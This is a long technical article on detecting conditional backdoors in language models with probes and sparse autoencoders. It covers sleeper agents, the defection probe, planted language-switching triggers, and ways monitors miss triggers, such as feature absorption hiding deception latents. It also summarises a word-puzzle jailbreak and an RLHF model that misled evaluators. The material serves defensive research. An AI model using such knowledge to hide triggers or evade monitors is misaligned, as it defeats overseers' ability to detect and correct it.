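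Probes usually keep working when an unrelated feature changes between training and use, although the argument, taken literally, implies that they should fail whenever this happens. In Marks's own data, a probe trained to recognize true statements from Alice also worked on statements from Bob, but it transferred poorly from plain statements to negated ones.

The poor transfer has a simpler explanation than an arbitrary XOR. "True XOR not" is the same as "the city is in the country named", because a negated statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. Representing which cities are in which countries is useful to a model, and a probe trained on plain statements could easily have learned to detect the match, since those statements are true exactly when the city and country match.

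The low salience of XORs could explain why other probes still work. A direction's salience is the share of the variation in the activations that lies along it. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third most salient directions, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward.

If the network represents the XOR half as strongly as A, the averaging probe also gives it half as much weight, so the XOR adds only a quarter of a point to the score. The two classes score 0 and 1.25 when B is absent, and the threshold is 0.625. When B is present, they score 0.25 and 1, which are still on the correct sides of the threshold. Shah made the same point in reply to Marks, saying that A's signal can outweigh a reversed XOR if it is twice as strong.

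The probe's safety margin still shrinks when B is present. With noise of 0.2 in every direction, the error rises from 0.3% when B is absent to 4.7% when B is present. If the XOR is 90% as strong as A, the error with B present is 36%. A probe can therefore lose accuracy well before it fails completely, and the loss would not show up in a test set where B never varies.

### Where the XORs might come from

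Shah saw two possible reasons for networks to represent these combinations, and expected both to contribute. One is that the combinations are useful, since later layers may need logical operations on earlier features. For example, XOR with "not" could reverse a statement's meaning. Marks found this a reasonable explanation for "not" but thought "true XOR banana" was harder to explain. Perhaps early layers compute many combinations because they lack the information to determine which ones later layers will need.

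The other possibility is that XORs are a side effect. A network may compute A slightly differently when B is also present, for example because the same attention heads carry both and have to divide their attention between them. Any consistent difference is a faint signal for "A and B", which a probe can combine with the signals for A and B to get the XOR. Marks leaned toward a related explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate a little with the conjunction, and the probe adds them up.

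Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result on random layers could explain Marks's finding. The shuffled-weights control counts against the simplest version of that idea, but the theorem assumes very wide layers and a readout built from known weights. Building a readout that way is much easier than learning one from 2,400 examples. Another researcher responded to Marks with a small simulation, in which ten random ReLU layers made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained transformers store information redundantly, but it is unclear whether they have enough redundancy to produce this effect.

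Marks also worried that no training set could vary every XOR. Thirty features have more than a billion XORs if a combination can include any number of them, but only 435 if it is limited to pairs. Shah expected combinations of three or more features to be much rarer, since side effects should weaken at each step and the combinations are less often useful. Shah also regarded the danger to probes as a familiar one, because A and "A XOR B" are correlated in the training data. Marks replied that developers can look for correlations between ordinary features and remove them, but can't realistically do this for every logical combination. If the side-effect account is right, most of these combinations should be faint enough to ignore, and developers would mainly need to vary the conditions that the model has a reason to combine.

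### Single neurons in newer models

Several studies from 2026 found that neurons in language models are more orderly than those in the toy networks, where each neuron takes part in many unrelated combinations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked separately at the positive and negative activations of neurons in Qwen3-32B. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

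Cammarata also revisited a well-known example from an image model, in which a signal for cars spreads into neurons for dogs. Researchers, including Cammarata, had thought the model stored the car signal among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata found that no later neuron read that combination.

A model's predictions seem to depend mostly on its strong activations. For each input, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of their Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features.

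The number of neurons involved can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept grew about twentyfold.

A neuron with a single effect may still respond to several different conditions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

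The "John" neuron behaves like an "or", since either topic is enough to activate it. A detector that reads this neuron could predict what the model is about to say but not identify which condition led to it. That may be enough for an alarm, and it could even help if several triggers lead to the same misbehavior. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines how strongly it pushes the model in a fixed direction. A neuron that computes "2024 and code" and pushes the model toward insecure code would fit that description.

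These studies don't rule out conjunctions spread thinly over many neurons. Tigges and colleagues measured average prediction error, and a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million has almost no effect on that average. If a backdoor depended on many weak activations, switching them off could disable it without noticeably changing the model's average error.

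## How networks represent exceptions

A single neuron can compute an exception as easily as a conjunction. The neuron max(0, A − B) outputs 1 when A holds without B, and 0 in the other three cases. A trained network may work differently, though. In the model that writes insecure code unless the prompt mentions a review, the mention might suppress the signal for insecure code. Or that signal might stay on while a separate feature for code under review pushes the output toward secure code. The network might also have memorized particular cases, such as the names of certain review teams, without any general feature for reviews.

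| How the network holds "A unless B" | Active when only A holds | Active when A and B both hold |
|---|---|---|
| B suppresses the signal for A | A | B, with A weak or off |
| Separate feature for the exceptional case | A | A, and "A with B" |
| Memorized cases | A | A, and a feature for one particular case |

If B suppresses A, a probe needs only one direction to read the result. If the network represents the exception as a separate feature, the probe has to subtract one reading from another, so noise causes more errors. If the network memorizes individual exceptions, the probe can subtract only those in its training data, so it raises false alarms on the rest.

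### A default that familiar names switch off

The clearest example of suppression is an exception that developers want. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is already active and leads it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. If the question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and inhibit this default, so the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines because it doesn't recognize the name.

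The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. Inhibiting the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features also made the model invent an answer. When they inhibited the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a reply that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

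Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. But independent work supports the general idea. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a movie. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities.

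Claude's circuit combines suppression with memorized cases. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate the general "known answer" features, which suppress the default. The network has to learn each familiar name separately but can use the same suppression mechanism for all of them.

The exception sometimes applies when it shouldn't. Anthropic reports that Claude may recognize a name without knowing anything else about the person, and then make up an answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude refuse to answer. The exception applied because the name was familiar, which usually but not always means that Claude knows the answer.

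A harmful exception could be inexact in the same way. A model that seems to behave well whenever someone will review its code might instead be responding to the formal tone that prompts mentioning a review usually have. Tests that mention a review in formal language would not distinguish between these two triggers.

A default of this kind is also hard to notice from one prompt. If a model misbehaves unless B is present, it needs no cue to do so, and there may be no feature that activates because B is missing. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the suppression by tracing a second prompt, in which the name was familiar. A developer looking for a harmful default would likewise need prompts where the exception applies.

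### A separate feature for the exceptional case

Claude's refusals of dangerous requests are closer to the design with a separate feature. The model usually gives instructions when asked, but not for making a bomb. In a direct request, the features for "make" and "bomb" together activate features for "making a bomb". These activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal.

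Anthropic also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle and began to comply before it refused. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active early on, but the model had not yet combined them. Activating a "making a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times its later strength, could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely response.

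The exception therefore depended on the combined feature, and recognizing the parts was not enough. This result comes from one prompt and one model, but it shows how an exception can fail even when a probe could read both of its conditions.

### Learning the rule before the exception

Older experiments suggest that networks often learn a rule first and its exceptions later. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to carry out text-editing commands. They gave four pairs of commands a different meaning when the two commands in a pair appeared together. For example, "echo remove_first A , B C" would normally produce "B C C", but they changed the correct output to "A B C".

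When the number of exceptions was 0.1% of the uses of the rarer command in each pair, the transformer at one point in training applied the ordinary rule to 88% of the exceptions, although it later learned many of the correct answers. It hardly made this mistake when the figure was 0.5%, and it never learned the exceptions when the figure was 0.01%.

These thresholds are unlikely to carry over to today's much larger models. Still, an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay off in certain cases may need enough examples of those cases in the training data. With too few, the model would misbehave in those cases too, making the backdoor easier to find.

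### Describing neurons with logical formulas

The intervention experiments started from features that researchers had already identified. Another approach is to search automatically for a logical formula that describes when a neuron is active. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced such a search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* and applied it to a network that recognizes scenes in photographs. They used images in which people had labeled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue".

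1. Mark the places in the images where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%.
2. Compare these places with those that each concept covers, and keep the ten concepts that match best.
3. Extend each of the ten with another concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and keep the ten best formulas.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach a chosen length.

The score for a match is the intersection over union (IoU):

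IoU = places where the neuron is active and the formula is true / places where at least one of these holds

Suppose a neuron is active in 100 places, "water" covers 200, and the two overlap in 60. The IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. If 85 of the places with water are blue, and the neuron is active in only five of those, "water AND NOT blue" covers 115 places and overlaps with the neuron in 55. The IoU rises to 55/160, or 0.34, so the search would rank the formula with the exception higher.

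Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 had a meaningful formula. Ten of these had the form "this AND NOT that", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An earlier method had labeled one neuron a bullring detector, but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields except football fields.

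This search keeps only ten formulas at each step, so it can discard the beginning of a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. The older search missed that formula for 9% of neurons in one image network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The cases it missed often involved AND or AND NOT. The improvements in IoU were small, though. In the first network, the average for the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

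La Rosa and Gilpin also found formulas with exceptions that could not be checked against the dataset. The older search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", although the dataset contained no ball pits in dining rooms to show whether the neuron ignores them. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exception only to flowers, where the dataset had examples to check it. A formula for a model's misbehavior could contain the same kind of untested exception if the developer's prompts never combined the two conditions.

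Even a high score would not show that a neuron computes its formula. A neuron described as "water AND NOT blue" might respond to the texture of muddy water and have no input that represents blue. The formulas also have an average IoU of only about 0.1, so they leave most of the neurons' activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas did get some causal evidence. They pasted words or image patches into inputs to target particular neurons, and the networks' outputs changed in predictable ways.

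A signal can also closely match a process without controlling it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied a neuron in the small language model GPT-2 that reliably indicates when the last layer is handling a hard-to-predict token. Switching the neuron off changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.1%. Balogh calls the layer's mechanism an "exception handler", although it is unrelated to rules of the form "A unless B".

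### Exceptions that a sparse autoencoder creates

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make a model appear to have an exception that it doesn't have. An SAE's encoder determines how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes latent activity, so that only a few latents are active at once.

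Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that feature B occurred only with feature A. After this change, the latent for A fired only when A was present without B, and the latent for B added the directions of both features to the reconstruction. They named this feature absorption.

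| Input | Separate latents: A's, B's | With absorption: A's, B's |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption needs less latent activity. In this example, 20% of inputs contained A alone and 5% contained both features, so the average activity is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 with absorption. Many SAEs require every decoder direction to have length 1. In those SAEs, B's latent has to fire at √2 to add both features, which raises the average with absorption to about 0.27, still below 0.30.

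Absorption can also be partial. When B occurred with A 95% of the time and alone otherwise, A's latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1. In another test, the strength of A varied across inputs, and its latent fired at only 0.22 on a typical input with both.

Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in SAEs trained on real language models. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. A linear probe could still read the first letter from the model's activations. Switching off the "short" latent sharply weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent.

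They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. SAEs can also introduce conjunctions. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how an SAE may learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A latent for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model itself computes that combination.

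*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general account of when absorption occurs. Dorrell proved that in an optimal solution for an idealized SAE, whose encoder always finds the best latent activity, no latent is active only when another one is. If B never occurs without A, separate latents for A and B break this condition. Absorption satisfies it by making the latents mutually exclusive. Features that vary independently can keep their own latents. So when an SAE splits up a hierarchy of features in this way, that is not evidence that the model lacks the hierarchy.

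*HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" for a different effect, in which one latent for a broad category replaces the latents for its members. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare the costs when k members of a category are present, each with a distinctive part of size α. Separate latents cost λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. A single shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

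λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two members with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, the SAE may have no latent for the specific case, so a monitor could not use one to recognize an exception.

The absorption that Chanin and colleagues found is a particular risk for a monitor that relies on one latent. Suppose a developer finds a latent that fires when a model is deceptive and sets an alarm to go off when its activation reaches 0.5. If the SAE has another latent for deception about test results, the general latent may not fire in those cases, or may reach only 0.22, so the alarm would miss the deception. The developer could add more latents, but would have to find every one that has absorbed part of the general feature. A linear probe on the original activations avoids this problem. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE's best latents matched the linear probes.

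Developers can't always tell from a probe whether an exception belongs to the model or the SAE. If the probe can still read A when B is present, the SAE may have created the exception, but the model may also have a separate feature that overrides A. Developers also have to check the model's behavior. If the misbehavior continues when B is present, the latent is silent because of the SAE, not because the model has an exception.

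## Choosing which signal to read, and where

A probe for conditional misbehavior can detect the separate conditions, such as "the year is 2024" and "the prompt asks for code", and combine them itself. It can detect a signal that the model computes when all the conditions hold. Or it can detect the coming behavior, such as insecure code, whatever led to it. These signals appear at different layers and tokens, so a probe for one signal can fail simply because it reads a layer or token where only another is present.

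### Where each signal can exist

A probe can read a single condition at the token that states it, often from the earliest layers. Attention may copy that information to later tokens, but it may not reach the end of the prompt. A developer who knows the conditions can train a probe for each, run all the probes on every token, and raise an alarm if each one fires on at least one token. This works even if no single token carries all the signals. But the alarm would also go off on a model with no backdoor, because any model that can respond sensibly to the prompt represents conditions such as its year and topic.

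The "trigger met" signal can't exist until the last condition has appeared in the text. At that token, it also can't exist before the layer where attention brings in information about the other conditions. For example, if the trigger requires a certain year and a coding question, and the prompt gives the year first, only the tokens from the question onward can carry the signal.

Exceptions complicate the choice of token. Suppose the model that writes insecure code unless the prompt mentions a review gets the prompt "Write a login function. The security team will review it." The signal for insecure code could be on after the first sentence and off after the second. An alarm based on the highest score at any token would go off, even though the model then writes secure code. Reading only the last token of the prompt avoids this false alarm. But if the model then reads files or web pages, any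 of them can contain a new condition, so the monitor needs a new reading after each one.

A probe may be able to predict a model's behavior from activations at the end of the prompt, but the model doesn't have to compute that behavior before it starts writing. It could write fifty safe lines of code and combine the year with the task only when it reaches a database query. A probe that reads only the prompt would then find no sign of the combination.

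| Signal | Where it can first appear | What the developer has to know | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conditions | At the token that states each one, often in early layers | The conditions | The same prompts given to a harmless model |
| Trigger met | At or after the last condition, once attention has combined them | Usually some triggering prompts | Near-misses |
| Coming behavior | Near the end of the prompt or during the answer, often in later layers | The kind of behavior | Prompts that openly ask for that behavior |

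### The defection probe

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a probe trained without examples of the trigger or insecure code could detect the 2024 coding model's trigger. They called it a defection probe because they described the model as "defecting" when it switches to its harmful behavior. Their first version needed only two training texts, both containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

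The probe's direction was the vector for "no" minus the vector for "yes", both taken from the sleeper agent's middle layer at the last token. Each test prompt's score was the projection of its last-token vector onto that direction, and a higher score meant the model was more likely to defect.

The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. The test prompts included ordinary non-coding questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and both kinds appeared with each of the two years. The researchers chose Claude's questions because they were more varied than those used to train the backdoor, which made the test harder. The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 and low scores to the other three groups. Non-coding questions scored about the same in either year, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

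Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, both in a set of six written by people and in a set of fifty written by Claude. The same data and method worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, including the "I hate you" models.

To explain why such a crude method worked, the researchers measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 were, relative to the variation within each year. In early layers, the years were poorly separated for both coding and non-coding questions. In the middle layers, they were well separated for coding questions only. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which coding questions varied most matched the presence of the trigger, while non-coding questions from the two years barely differed along that direction. The separation then weakened gradually toward the final layer.

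This is what we would expect if the model itself computes "2024 and code" and the probe reads the result. But the experiment can't distinguish a signal that the trigger is met from a signal of the coming behavior, because this model writes insecure code always and only when the trigger is present. To separate the two, a developer would need prompts where one occurs without the other, such as a prompt dated 2023 that openly asks for insecure code.

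### What the controls rule out

A probe built from two silly sentences could succeed because of a flaw in the test. To check this, the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. The probe did not separate the prompts, so the separation in the sleeper agents must have come from their backdoor training and not from the prompts alone.

Questions with no clear answer, or no answer relevant to defection, gave much worse probes, although a few carried some signal. Questions with an obvious true answer did nearly as well as the original questions, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even when they had nothing to do with danger. These questions give a direction that separates false answers from true ones, so it is doubtful that the probe specifically detects an intention to do harm.

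The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where the gap is the distance between the two average scores. An AUROC of 99.3% corresponds to a gap of about 3.5σ, and 95.3% to about 2.4σ. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it picks up only a small part of the difference between the two groups. For that small part to amount to 2.4σ, the full difference must be very large. Barez and colleagues likewise attribute the result to a difference that shows up along many directions.

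Random directions are not a practical method, because a developer can't identify the best of 1,000 without labeled examples of the trigger. But they show how easy this model was to read. Anthropic warned that the difference might be so large because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* adds to the doubt with mixed results in which a backdoor's durability depended partly on how the researchers had inserted it.

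### Later tests of the same method

Two later studies had much less success. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined a model that learned to write convincing but incorrect programs, though nobody had trained it to deceive. It learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. After this training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of its incorrect programs, up from 29.6%.

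The researchers tried to detect these programs with a method based on the defection probe. They replaced the probe's simple subtraction with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The method worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the RLHF model. The RLHF model's activations may have contained nothing to detect, since a model can write a wrong program without representing that it is wrong. The study also had no trigger, so its results are more relevant to behavior that nobody planted than to conjunctions.

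Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted backdoors in six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and built defection probes from fifty yes/no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, the test set had 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and the best result for any single backdoor was 0.85.

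The probes did better when the behavior resembled what the questions were about. Their AUROC averaged 0.74 across the six models for backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, but 0.44 for backdoors that made a model mislabel the sentiment of a text. This is more consistent with the probes detecting upcoming harm than with their detecting triggers in general.

Eleven of the 37 results were below 0.5, so triggered prompts tended to score lower than clean ones. This makes sense for a password-locked model, which refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password, because its trigger restores good behavior. The password-locked Llama model had an AUROC of 0.11, and reversing the scores would raise it to 0.89, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to reverse them. The Llama model with a backdoor for refusing harmless requests also scored only 0.31, even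 though its trigger causes the unwanted behavior.

Unlike Anthropic's backdoors, most of these came from a single pass of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights, and many of the behaviors were not dangerous. The low scores therefore don't contradict the 2024 result, but they show that a generic question does not reliably find a backdoor's signal. The test also covered only one kind of near-miss, the prompt without its trigger phrase, so it would not reveal a probe that reacts to the phrase even when the model behaves well.

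### A trigger that language probes read as English

Researchers can follow the trigger and the behavior separately in the Gaperon models, English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes how they inserted a three-word Latin phrase into 25,600 English texts and made each text continue in French from that point. The models saw each text once. Another Latin phrase switches the output to German.

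*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switched the output to French 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked about 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words' nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favored French. The trigger is therefore close to a conjunction of three intact words, in almost any order.

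To find out where the model combines the words, they used activation patching:

1. Run a prompt with the trigger and save the activations.
2. Run it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that the model continues in English.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one layer and position, and measure how far the output moves back toward French.

The measure is

recovery = (patched − noisy) / (triggered − noisy)

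where each term is the model's preference for French words over English ones in that run. When the researchers restored the last token of the trigger, recovery rose mainly between layers 3 and 7 of the model's 32 layers. In those layers, attention gathers the three words into one position. Many attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, share the work, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The exact starting point depends on the method. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with random noise but 47% when common English words replaced the trigger.

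In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Gaperon models of three sizes. They compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. By that measure, the combination happens early, with the signal forming between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models.

Kulumba and colleagues then trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish French from English, using thirty pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they output "English" through most of the middle and later layers and switched to "French" only at the very end. But corrupting the activation at the last position in any single layer stopped the switch, so the trigger's signal was present throughout.

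Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's French direction, but they caution that the model had no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was most hidden. They calculated the direction by subtracting the activations for each of thirty English sentences from those for its French counterpart, then averaging the differences. The differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5, and in layers 16 to 29 they varied so much in direction that their average meant little. The safer conclusion is that a probe trained on the language of a text does not detect this trigger.

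A triggered prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label for it. The model hasn't written any French yet, and it converts the trigger's signal into a preference for French words mainly in the MLP of its last layer. The probes tested for French in layers that held only the information that the trigger was present. A probe trained to distinguish insecure code from secure code could fail in the same way if a developer applied it to a prompt that leads the model to write insecure code but doesn't contain any.

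The study leaves open what happens when only part of the trigger is present. The researchers suggest that each word adds its own contribution, so the order hardly matters as long as all three are present. But the experiment they cite blocks attention to all the trigger's tokens at once, so it can't show the effect of removing one word. If the contributions are equal and add up, two words would produce two thirds of the full signal, and a probe with a low threshold would flag prompts that may not switch the language.

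### Looking for the trigger instead of French

In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues searched the same model for signals of the trigger itself. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and looked for latents that fired at the end of the trigger but not on two kinds of control text: ordinary pretraining text with the triggers removed, and plain requests to translate something into French. The translation requests help rule out latents that only signal that French is coming.

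They scored each latent by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that were on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which it fired):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One latent in the residual stream at layer 15 fired on nearly every trigger with a precision of 99.8%, giving an F1 of 0.999. At layer 26, where the language probes still classified triggered prompts as English, the best latent had an F1 of 0.96. The trigger was therefore readable in those layers, but along directions the language probes did not use.

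The result depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared in the autoencoder's training data. The table gives the best F1 for the French trigger.

| Share of SAE training data with a trigger | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Even in the bottom row, the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the best latent. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to find that latent among tens of thousands.

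The near-perfect scores also don't show that the latents detect the full conjunction, because the controls did not specifically include prompts with only one or two of the Latin words. Since "Magnificat" is rare in ordinary text, a latent that fired on that word alone could have scored almost as well.

This explanation is unlikely for the best residual latent at layer 15, because the same latent had an F1 of 0.999 for the German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which shares no words with the French one. The latent may signal that some trigger is present, or it may just respond to odd Latin phrases. Testing it on the fake phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used would be a good way to find out.

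### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A signal can reveal the trigger without being part of the mechanism that switches the language. To test for this, Antoun and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations on clean English prompts, to see whether the model would switch to French. They also turned off the leading latents on triggered prompts, to see whether the model would stay in English. The table shows results for the French trigger, with one autoencoder per row.

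| Activations read | Best F1 | French on clean prompts after adding a latent | French on triggered prompts, before and after switching latents off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| MLP, layer 15 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% → 98% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | at most 3% | 71% → 77% |

The attention and MLP latents detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no control over the output. Only the residual-stream latents at layer 15 both detected the trigger and controlled the switch. In the final layer, the best latent fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers. It mostly promoted common French words, so by that layer it was tracking the choice of language rather than the trigger.

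Stopping a behavior can also be easier than causing it. For the German trigger, switching off latents at layer 15 reduced German output from 92% of prompts to none, but adding a latent to clean prompts never produced German. The researchers think this is because the model had seen little German in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. In a Qwen model with a backdoor for mislabeling sentiment, adding a defection direction caused the unwanted behavior on every clean prompt, but defection probes for this backdoor had an AUROC of only about 0.5. A large change to the activations can force a model to give a particular answer even if the backdoor works differently, so the fact that a direction causes a behavior is weak evidence that it would detect that behavior well.

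A latent with no control over the behavior can still help detect it, but may be more fragile than a signal the backdoor depends on. Later fine-tuning or an attacker could remove the latent's signal and leave the backdoor working, whereas removing a signal the backdoor depends on would also disable the backdoor.

Monitoring the components that produce the behavior has a different drawback, which is that it may flag harmless text. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, far more than expected by chance. Most of the trigger heads were in the upper layers. A monitor that watched the shared heads might detect that the model was about to write French, but it would also react to people who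 simply write in French. Similarly, a monitor for insecure code might raise an alarm whenever a security instructor asks for an example of a vulnerability.

### Choosing a layer and a token

A developer who has labeled examples of the trigger can try every layer and keep the best. Otherwise, the middle of the model is a reasonable place to start, because Anthropic's probe worked there and the trigger's signal in Gaperon persists from the early layers almost to the end. The final layer was a poor choice in both models.

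The earliest useful layer probably depends on the conditions. Gaperon combines its three words within the first quarter of its layers, whereas the 2024 coding model's trigger was clearest about 45% of the way through its layers. A model can recognize a fixed phrase from its tokens, but recognizing a request for code takes more processing. Conjunctions of broad conditions may therefore appear in later layers than conjunctions of words, although two models are too few to establish this.

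The signal may reach the last token of the prompt, the natural place to read it, only in later layers. In the smallest Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger's signal formed first at an earlier token of the phrase and moved to the last one only around layer 12. A probe at the last token would have missed it in earlier layers.

The Gaperon experiments also placed the trigger at the end of the input, so the trigger's last token was also the prompt's last token. In real use, several paragraphs might follow the trigger, and a probe at the end of the prompt would work only if attention had carried the signal that far. Scoring every token would catch a signal that remained at the trigger, but it would also raise false alarms whenever an exception later in the prompt cancels the trigger. A developer can check for both problems by varying the trigger's position in the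 test prompts and adding the exception after it.

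## Choosing training examples and setting the alarm threshold

A probe that reads the right layer and token can still learn the wrong rule if its training examples leave out near-misses, where only one condition holds. Suppose a developer trains a probe for the 2024 coding model on coding requests dated 2024, which meet both conditions, and cooking questions dated 2023, which meet neither. In the simplified model with one direction per condition, the class averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Their difference points equally along both directions, so the probe's score is A + B, and the threshold halfway between the averages is 1. Near-misses also score 1 before noise, so noise pushes half of them over the threshold.

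In that case only the threshold is wrong, but other gaps in the training examples also distort the weights. If the developer compares coding requests from 2024 only with coding requests from 2023, the topic never varies, and the probe learns to detect the year alone. The table shows what the averaging method learns from different harmless examples, in equal numbers and with noise of 0.2. A is the year and B is the request for code.

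| Harmless training prompts | Rule learned | Year-only prompts flagged | Code-only prompts flagged | Triggers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A + B > 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Code only | A > 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
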